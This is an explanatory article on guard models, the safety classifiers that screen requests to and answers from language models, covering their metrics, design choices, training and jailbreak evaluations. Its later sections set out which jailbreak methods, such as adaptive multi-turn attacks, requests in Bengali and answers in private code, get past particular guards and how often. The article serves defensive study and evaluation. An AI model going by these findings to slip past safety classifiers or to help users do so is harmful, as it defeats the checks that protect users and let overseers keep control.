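# Guard models for language models: how well a separate safety classifier works, what memory it needs, and when to use one

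## What a guard model does and how its performance is measured

A guard model is a language model that classifies users' requests to another language model, or that model's answers before users receive them, as harmful or harmless. The surrounding software then blocks whatever the guard model labels harmful. The model that answers the user is called the guarded model. It usually has some training of its own against harmful requests, and guard models exist because that training can fail.

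Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a model will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as any other recipe. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, a tendency known as its built-in safety.

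A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse to give. In *SoK*, a survey and comparison of defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks by how attackers make them: by hand, with a search algorithm, with the help of another language model, by disguising the request (in a rare language, for example), or by working towards it over several turns of conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. They reason that a layperson trying to make something like a chemical weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions.

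### The path of a request

A chatbot can run one check before the guarded model and another after it. The first is an input classifier, a guard model that reads only the user's request and either allows or blocks it. If it blocks the request, the software returns a stock refusal and the guarded model never runs. If it allows the request, the guarded model writes an answer, which may itself be a refusal. The second check then examines that answer, and if the answer fails, the software replaces it with a message such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

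Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A guard model that checks only complete answers either delays the display or risks letting the user read harmful text first. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier, a guard model that reads only the answer, to estimate after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The software stops the stream once the estimate passes a set limit.

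A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor study at Anthropic, describes attackers who got the guarded model to reply in a kind of private code, with innocent words standing in for dangerous ones. Only someone who had also read the request could tell what the answer meant. The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its request. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the guarded model produces them. Human testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query with the exchange classifier.

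The names vary between papers, which can confuse readers comparing results. Many papers use the terms "prompt classification" and "response classification". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define response classification as the probability of a label given both the request and the answer, so a guard model doing "response classification" is normally an exchange classifier. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues, however, reads only the answer.

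### When an attack succeeds

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard model allows the exchange and the guarded model produces harmful content. A jailbreak therefore fails if the guarded model refuses to answer, or if the guard model blocks it before it reaches a guarded model that would have complied.

This is why two different rates appear in evaluations. The pass rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the guard model lets through, whatever happens afterwards. The attack success rate is the share that end in harmful content from the whole system. For an input classifier the two are related by simple multiplication:

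attack success rate = pass rate × share of the passed attempts that the guarded model answers harmfully

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts and the input classifier passes 80. The guarded model refuses 60 of those and complies with 20. The pass rate is then 40% and the attack success rate is 10%.

The pass rate and the attack success rate are hard to interpret without a third figure, the attack success rate with no guard model. Wang and colleagues averaged results over nine attack methods. When Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, checked requests, the pass rate was 70% and the attack success rate was 23%. Without a guard model, the attack success rate was 24%, so nearly all of the protection came from the language model's built-in safety. When Llama Guard checked answers instead, both rates were 22.5%. They are equal because, at that stage, Wang and colleagues count a pass only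 when harmful content reaches the guard model and gets through, so a refusal by the language model doesn't count as a pass.

Studies also differ in how they decide what counts as harmful content. Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Sharma and colleagues compared answers with those of a model without safeguards and, in their bounty programme, counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half as many points. Automatic graders can overcount successful attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 answers that one common grader had marked harmful and found that only 3 gave actionable help. Attack success rates from studies that use different graders are therefore hardly comparable.

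### How a language model becomes a classifier

Automatic moderation predates the chatbots it is now used on. Google's Perspective API, from 2017, scores online comments for toxicity, and *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) described OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., December 2023) argued that such tools were poorly suited to conversations with an AI because they did not distinguish between a user, who mostly asks for information, and an assistant, which mostly supplies it. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy, used a small model, and was available only as a remote service, so customers could not retrain it. Meta's replacement, Llama Guard, was a full language model that anyone could download.

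Llama Guard is a language model whose input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a policy that lists numbered categories of forbidden content, the conversation, and the required format of the reply. The model computes probabilities for the next token, which should be "safe" or "unsafe" because of the required format. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message, and "unsafe" followed by the number of the criminal planning category for the assistant's message.

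Behind each token's probability lies a raw value, its logit. Write *u* for the logit of "unsafe" and *s* for the logit of "safe". Setting every other token aside, the guard model's score is

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If *u* is 2.0 and *s* is 0.5, the score is 0.82. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents Google's family of guard models, applies essentially the same formula to the tokens "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text violates the policy.

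The system flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) picks the more likely of the two labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. An operator can make the system stricter by lowering the threshold, but only if the guard model outputs its score, and some output only the label.

A guard model's score of 0.95 may not mean a 95% chance that the text is harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this for nine guard models. They sorted each model's predictions into bins by confidence, measured the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct labels, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The lowest average gap was 14.4 percentage points on requests and 11.4 on answers, and for several models most predictions had between 90% and 100% confidence. Newer models are not always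 better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives average gaps of 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7 for its successor, Llama Guard 4.

A guard model's score also doesn't track how serious the harm is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled texts by severity and tuned a separate threshold for strict, moderate and loose policies. Even with these separate thresholds, the F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, defined below) of Qwen3Guard, a recent guard model, dropped by 19.2% on requests from the strict policy to the loose one. Raising the threshold left only the texts that the model was most confident were harmful, and these were often not the most harmful ones. It is safest to treat the score as a ranking, with a cut-off that the operator has to find by experiment.

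### Counting the errors

A guard model errs when it misses a harmful item or flags a harmless one. The counts below are invented for one guard model that classifies a test set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
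| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% | 92% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 90 | 90% | 9% | 50% | 0.64 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model flags. At a threshold of 0.5 that is 80 out of 100. (Many papers call it the true positive rate.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000. Precision looks at the flagged items only and gives the share that deserved it, 80 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, writes out as

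F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each lower threshold in the table catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 10 more harmful requests and blocks 70 more harmless ones. No metric can determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on what the missed requests could lead to.

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common harmful items are in the test set. If the same guard model, at the middle threshold, receives the 100 harmful requests mixed with 100,000 harmless ones, it still catches 80 and still flags 2% of the harmless requests, which is now 2,000. Precision falls from 80% to about 4%, and F1 from 0.80 to 0.07. Real traffic looks more like this mixture than the original one. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. Plain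 accuracy is useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. Published tests also show how sensitive precision is when harmful items are rare. On a set of 945 answers, 6.5% of them harmful, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that fifteen extra false positives and one extra miss lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

Researchers also compute F1 in different ways. Some report F1 for the harmful class, while others average it with F1 for the harmless class. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", the score at whichever threshold works best on each test. An operator who chooses a threshold in advance may not reach that score.

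Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a deployed system has to use one particular threshold, usually one with very few false positives, and AUROC averages over all of them. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold used. Tehabsim and colleagues found examples of this in detectors that read the guarded model's internal signals. These are not guard models, but the metrics are calculated the same way. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. With a different guarded model, the same detector's recall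 on that family rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more informative. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. To find the threshold for a given rate, the operator runs the guard model on a large set of harmless requests and sorts the scores. For a 1% rate on 1,000 requests, the operator sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

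The measured false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are used. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the guarded model.

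## Choosing a kind of guard model

Most guard models still follow Llama Guard's design, checking text against a list of forbidden categories and giving a short verdict (*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, 2026). Some newer models let the operator define harm, some write out their reasoning before the verdict, and some judge an answer token by token. An operator can also prompt a general model instead of using a specialised one.

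The table lists guard models that anyone can download. Sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the learned numbers inside a model.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Definition of harm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral | 3B | A question from the operator | "Yes" or "no", converted to a score |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4B | Built-in list or operator's policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" for request and answer, with categories; reasoning optional |
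| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | Built-in or operator's criteria | "Yes" or "no"; reasoning optional |
| AprielGuard | ServiceNow | 8B | Built-in lists of harms and attacks | One verdict on harm, one on attack; reasoning optional |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21B or 117B | Operator's policy | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | Built-in list | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", with a category |
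| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | List in the prompt | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Up to 27B | Four kinds of harm | "Yes" or "No", converted to a score |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 7B | Built-in | Labels for harmful request, harmful answer and refusal |

### A fixed list of harms or the operator's own policy

Makers of guard models disagree about what to forbid. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets out a built-in list of nine entries, including copyright violation and false information about government actions. ShieldGemma targets only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. An operator who installs either model also adopts its maker's policy. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list can be correct, because the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

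Qwen3Guard's test results show how much the policy matters. The model has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a public test set of requests, the 8B model's F1 is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, also public, it is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The model's verdicts are the same in both modes, but the people who labelled the two test sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

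Few texts in the training data were clearly controversial, so Alibaba's Qwen team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to answer "safe" and the other "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and the team marked a text as controversial when the pair disagreed. The label gives operators one coarse adjustment but doesn't let them add their own categories.

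Llama Guard is more flexible because its list of harm categories is in the prompt, where an operator can edit it. Meta kept this design as it moved to newer base models. Llama Guard 2 has 8B parameters, Llama Guard 3 comes in 8B and 1B versions, and Llama Guard 4 has 12B parameters and also accepts images.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, uses a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", instead of a list of categories. Its input also includes an instruction that sets the context and strictness, and the text or image to judge. It calculates the score from the logits of "yes" and "no", using the same formula as Llama Guard.

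A model trained carelessly on this format could learn to ignore the question and answer "yes" to anything unpleasant. The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) describes how Mistral tried to prevent that. Of the 54.1 million training examples, 45.2 million are texts from public datasets, recast as questions, and 4.5 million involve images. For the other 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. A text about a kidnapping, say, would appear once with a question about kidnapping and the answer "yes", and again with a question about physical violence and the answer "no". Since the text is the same, the model can get both right only by using the question.

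This appears to have worked, at least on Mistral's own test, where Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% across fine-grained categories. Mistral created the test categories separately from the training categories and used different language models to write the examples. But it used the same rewriting method for both sets of examples, so the result may not carry over to the longer, messier policies that companies write.

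Custom policies also have practical drawbacks. Shieldstral answers one question per call, so checking ten policies separately takes ten calls. According to Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, an operator can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but a "yes" then doesn't identify the category. IBM's Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria as well as its built-in ones, but IBM warns that custom definitions need testing. IBM has trained and tested the model only on English.

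Applying several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a test that gave the model several policies together and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version scored 46.3%.

An operator worried about the usual harms has little reason to write a custom policy, because a fixed list comes with published test results and its verdicts include a harm category. A custom policy makes sense when the built-in list would block something the product is meant to do. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (released June 2026) supports both approaches. In the model card's example, the default policy would flag a user's question about supplements for lowering cholesterol, but a custom policy that allows general health and diet advice lets it through.

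### A verdict at once or reasoning first

Shieldstral generates only one token, while gpt-oss-safeguard first writes an analysis of the text under the operator's policy and then gives its verdict. Its two versions have 21B and 117B parameters but use only 3.6B and 5.1B of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows a typical setup, in which the policy goes into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the software adds a request to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

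The main advantage of written reasoning is that people can read it. A moderator handling a complaint can see which rule the model applied, and an operator can spot a badly worded policy. The evidence that reasoning also improves accuracy is weak, even on policies the model has never seen. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on nine sets of custom-policy examples with reasoning on and off. Scores rose on five sets, fell on three and didn't change on one. The average was 0.85 either way. The biggest gain was on a policy for game development (from 0.72 to 0.83) and the biggest loss was on one for film production (from 0.86 to 0.73).

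*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that writes no text matched a far larger reasoning guard model. The paper suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation may not need it. In either case, operators should turn reasoning on only after it has improved results on their own data.

The written reasoning is also a poor guide to why a model reached its verdict. ServiceNow trained *AprielGuard* (2025) on about 328,000 synthetic examples with explanations. A language model wrote those explanations from prompts that depended on the correct label and, for unsafe texts, named the categories violated, so AprielGuard learned from explanations written after the answer was known. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy it was asked to apply.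 In NVIDIA's cholesterol example, the model settles the question in a few short sentences and spends the rest of its reasoning on whether to print a line about an answer that doesn't exist.

Reasoning takes time and computation too. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning classifier assesses, and sometimes runs the reasoning classifier in the background while the user carries on. This suggests using reasoning guard models for second opinions, appeals and labelling training data, and one-token verdicts for ordinary traffic. Some models can do both. Granite Guardian 4.1 returns either a quick yes/no score or a full reasoning trace, according to its Ollama page, and AprielGuard and Nemotron 3.5 have a similar switch.

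LLaDA-Guard, an 8B model from September 2026, estimates how probable the text is given each label and compares the results, whereas most guard models estimate how probable each label is given the text. *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduced LLaDA-Guard, argues that its method gives the model more to learn from, because the training signal comes from the whole passage under review instead of a single verdict token.

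### A prompted general model or a fine-tuned one

Anyone with access to a capable chat model can turn it into a guard model by writing a prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) takes much more work, but it usually gives a classifier that is better and often one that is cheaper to run.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on jailbreaks meant to extract chemical-weapons information. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. They also fine-tuned a pair of classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The fine-tuned pair was the most robust to jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals on real traffic and cost the least to run. Adding more examples to the prompt generally helped, but it made every call longer, and the prompted model still didn't match the fine-tuned pair.

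OpenAI's results show the same pattern, with smaller gaps. On the multi-policy test, the general model gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5% and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, against 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model fine-tuned from gpt-oss-120b. But on ToxicChat, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A prompted model is a reasonable way to start, or to cover a risk that has no labelled data yet.

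Fine-tuning also makes mistakes easier to fix. When testers find a kind of attack that gets through, developers can add examples of it and retrain.

Getting the data is the difficult part, because chat models refuse to write harmful answers. The Qwen team got these answers from base models, which have had no safety training. NVIDIA trained a 4B model to write unsafe answers, and ServiceNow used its own uncensored models. Developers can also use public data. Ai2, a research institute, released the training set for its guard model WildGuard, and developers of later guard models have reused that data.

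Every example also needs a label. Qwen3Guard had over 1.19 million examples, too many to check by hand, so larger Qwen models voted on the labels. On a sample with human labels, their verdicts reached an F1 above 0.9, which is good but leaves some errors for the guard model to learn. The team also wrote pairs of similar requests, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to stop the model from treating a harmless word like "make" as a warning sign.

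Developers disagree about whether to build a guard model from a base model or a chat model. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a base model. Starting from a chat model made the classifier worse, probably because the chat model had already learned its own definition of harm. It might flag any discussion of explosives, for example, when the classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons. But the Qwen team and NVIDIA both started from chat models, and Mistral made Shieldstral by averaging a chat model's parameters with those of two fine-tuned versions. Mistral reports that the chat model's ability to follow instructions carried over to moderation. These findings are compatible, because that ability helps a model that must apply whatever policy it receives, but a classifier with one narrow definition of harm doesn't need the chat model's earlier training.

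### The complete text or each token

Requests arrive complete, so an input classifier can judge the whole text at once. An output classifier can either wait for the complete answer or judge it token by token as it is generated, which is somewhat less accurate. Qwen3Guard comes in both forms. Over six test sets of answers, the 8B version had an average F1 of 83.6 when it judged complete text and 80.4 when it judged token by token, according to figures collected by Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) in *Predict, Don't React*.

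Sharma and colleagues also found that, for both requests and answers, a classifier that gave its verdict as a word did better than one with a value head, a small added component that turns the model's internal state after each token into a number. They suggest that writing a word is closer to what the model learned in its original training. They used the classifier that writes a word for requests, but chose a value head for answers because the value head made streaming simple. An operator whose product shows only finished answers, such as a tool that drafts reports overnight, has no reason to choose the value head.

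### Training from a written constitution

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published a method for training guard models from a constitution, a set of written rules about which content is harmful or harmless. Their example covers chemical weapons.

The harmful part of the constitution lists topics such as acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and covers three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, cleaning products and school lessons; topics unrelated to chemistry or harm, such as workout plans; and requests that are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as making a fake ID. The last group counts as harmless here because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, and other safeguards can deal with harms such as forgery.

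Adding training examples based on the harmless rules improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, even though the training data already contained a large pool of harmless text. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the operator has to raise the threshold, and more attacks then score below it.

From the constitution, the researchers built the training data in several steps:

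1. **Requests and answers.** A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with anything, wrote requests covering every category in the constitution. It then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. **Augmentation.** The researchers made many variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the system message or wrapping it in a known jailbreak, and by combining these changes. The meaning stayed the same, so the label did too.
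3. **Automated red teaming.** The helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invented new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns.
4. **A pool of harmless text.** Outside contractors supplied ordinary requests and answers, to keep false positives down.

The researchers then fine-tuned one model on requests (the input classifier) and another on answers. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a private code.

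The value of automated red teaming is uncertain. It improved the first version of the classifiers, which faced human attackers in a bounty programme. The researchers left it out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories and interfered with training. They advise checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. More training data, more kinds of augmentation and a larger classifier had clearer effects, and all generally raised recall at a fixed false positive rate.

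The method falls between a fixed list and a custom policy. The developer writes the rules, but they are built into the classifier's parameters, so adding a new one means generating more data and retraining. Shieldstral, by contrast, can switch policies from one request to the next. The extra effort makes most sense for a narrow, serious risk whose definition rarely changes. The method also requires a model that will write harmful answers, which many operators don't have. They can instead download a guard model that someone else trained in a similar way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduced one for requests in July, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduced one for answers in November.

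### The streaming output classifier

Sharma and colleagues trained their streaming output classifier on answers with one label each. An answer has *T* tokens and a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate, after token *t*, of the probability that *y* is 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, a measure of its error:

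loss = λ × N + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

BCE(y, p) = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a harmless answer this is −ln(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small and grows rapidly as p approaches 1. N is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including N keeps the model from losing its general language ability while it learns to classify.

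The value head produces a number *z*ₜ after each token, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes it into a probability. The simplest choice is to use that probability directly, so that *p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ). The alternative is the highest probability so far:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

The maximum score matches what happens in use, because the software stops the answer as soon as any score passes the threshold. One false alarm therefore cuts off a harmless answer, even if the score would have dropped again ten tokens later.

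A harmless answer of 100 tokens might score 0.05 everywhere except at token 10, where the score jumps to 0.9. With direct scoring, the jump counts once and the penalties add up to about 7.4. With the maximum, the 0.9 carries over to all 90 remaining tokens and the total is about 210. Training with the maximum therefore penalizes isolated false alarms much more heavily. For a harmful answer, the maximum makes the classifier's task easier, because once the harmful passage has a high score, low scores on the harmless sentences that follow don't increase the penalty.

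The drawback is that each penalty now depends on a single token, the one with the highest score, so the model learns from very few positions at a time and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues solved this by starting with direct scoring and gradually switching:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

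A classifier could recognise harmful answers reliably and still stop them too late. To check for this, the researchers took the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the software would have stopped it. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers were still harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

Kavumba and colleagues object to giving every token the label of the complete answer, because an opening such as "The" or "I" then counts as unsafe whenever the answer later turns harmful. With direct scoring, this matters less than it seems to. The same openings also occur in harmless answers, and the total penalty for an opening is lowest when its score equals the proportion of answers with that opening that were harmful. But a longer opening may occur only once in the training data, leaving the classifier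 only one label for it.

StreamGuard better estimates the risk of a partial answer by considering several possible endings. For each partial answer, four language models each wrote four continuations. An existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored all 16, and the average score became the training target. A partial answer that usually continues harmlessly gets a low target even if the original answer became harmful, but one that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high target before any dangerous detail has appeared.

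The streaming version of Qwen3Guard looks for the point at which an answer has already become unsafe, so its training data needs a label for each token. *Kelp* (2025) presents another streaming guard model that needs only one label per answer, and points out that producing token labels with large models adds to the cost.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8B versions of StreamGuard and the streaming Qwen3Guard on 813 unsafe answers. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe passage, usually a sentence, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Even with these flags, a user could have read most of the unsafe passage before the guard caught it.

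## Testing a guard model against jailbreaks

Most of the test sets mentioned so far measure how well a guard model's labels match those of human labellers. A jailbreak test adds an opponent who rewrites a harmful request until it gets past the defences. The result depends on how hard the opponent tries and whether they account for the guard model in their attack.

### Nine attacks on one guarded model

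Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with nine methods, first with no guard and then with each of thirteen guardrail configurations. Some configurations use the same guard model and differ only in whether it runs before or after the guarded model. Others use no guard model. One of these randomly swaps characters in the prompt to break attacks that depend on exact wording.

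Three of the attacks are fixed lists of prompts, so every guard receives the same text. Three more are fitted to Llama-3 but not to the guard. The last three are adaptive, meaning the attacking software revises its prompts based on the results, so each guard receives different text.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for three guard models used as input classifiers. One of them, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

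| Type of attack | Attempts | No guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online (fixed) | 1,000 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Search algorithm, unreadable text | 100 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Search algorithm, readable text | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompts refined by a language model (adaptive) | 100 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
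| Mutated templates (adaptive) | 100 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Request split into parts | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Requests in Bengali (fixed) | 315 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Multi-turn conversations (fixed) | 600 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Multi-turn conversations (adaptive) | 100 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Average of the nine | | 23.7 | 22.7 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The averages in the bottom row depend heavily on X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack in which several language models plan a conversation together and revise it as they go. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly every guard. With X-Teaming included, Llama Guard prevents almost none of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the best guard model prevents fewer than half. Across the other eight attacks, the average success rate is 15.2% with no guard and 4.1% with WildGuard. WildGuard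 therefore prevents almost three-quarters of the successes on those eight attacks, but none on X-Teaming.

We can also count every attempt equally, so that the 1,000 prompts collected online weigh ten times as much as the 100 X-Teaming conversations. The rate then falls from about 16% with no guard to about 9% with WildGuard. All three pairs of averages are correct, but you can't use any of them to predict what will happen to a particular product, because real attackers use whatever works instead of dividing their efforts evenly among nine methods.

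More than half of WildGuard's average improvement comes from a single row, the mutated templates, where the rate drops from 49% to zero. An operator whose model already resists that attack without a guard would gain much less.

WildGuard let 80% of the Bengali requests through, compared with 3% of the jailbreaks collected online. Llama Guard let 95% of the Bengali requests through, and GuardReasoner 35%. The Bengali row looks reassuring only because Llama-3 itself rarely gave a fully harmful answer to those requests. If the guarded model were more willing to answer harmful questions in Bengali, WildGuard would fail to prevent most of the harmful answers.

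Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate will often fall between 4% and 16%. So WildGuard probably didn't make X-Teaming stronger, even though the attack's measured success rate rose from 91% to 96%, and the table gives no good reason to prefer GuardReasoner to WildGuard. Even zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

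Wang and colleagues also tested three guard models that read the guarded model's answers as well, to see whether input classifiers did poorly on multi-turn attacks because they see too little of the conversation. On the fixed conversations, WildGuard did no better this way than as an input classifier (14.8% against 15.0%), and X-Teaming still succeeded 95% of the time. X-Teaming's lowest success rate was 64%, against a method that examines the guarded model's gradients (the signals used in training) instead of using a separate guard model.

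All three guard models in the table are old. The Llama Guard tested is the original 2023 version, and the other two date from 2024 and early 2025. The results are still useful for showing where guards fail, but they shouldn't be used to rank today's guard models.

### Small classifiers against language models

A guard model with billions of parameters is worth using only if it catches jailbreaks that a much smaller classifier would miss. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, tests this by comparing fifteen defences. It measures how well each defence distinguishes malicious prompts from harmless ones, so its results are detection rates, not attack success rates.

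The researchers trained four simple classifiers on eighteen pooled datasets, almost all public. The simplest was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which classifies a prompt only by the words that occur in it. The other three were fine-tuned versions of BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, language models small enough to run on almost any computer. The researchers tested everything on unused prompts from the same eighteen datasets and on nine datasets not used in training.

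| Defence | Recall, same datasets | Recall, new datasets | Precision, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 98.7% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 68.8% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 45.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 39.8% |

(The division into "same" and "new" means nothing for the last two rows, because their makers trained them on other data.)

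DeBERTa came close to the recall of Granite Guardian, an 8B guard model, and raised fewer false alarms. The precision figures are low mainly because only 376 of the 10,703 prompts from new datasets were malicious. With that mix, DeBERTa's precision of 53% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3%.

A classifier's training data seems to matter more than its design. One of the other defences, a downloadable detector from ProtectAI, is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but its recall was 22% on the first test and 55% on the second. ProtectAI built it mainly to catch prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), so part of the gap arises because the two classifiers were built to flag different things.

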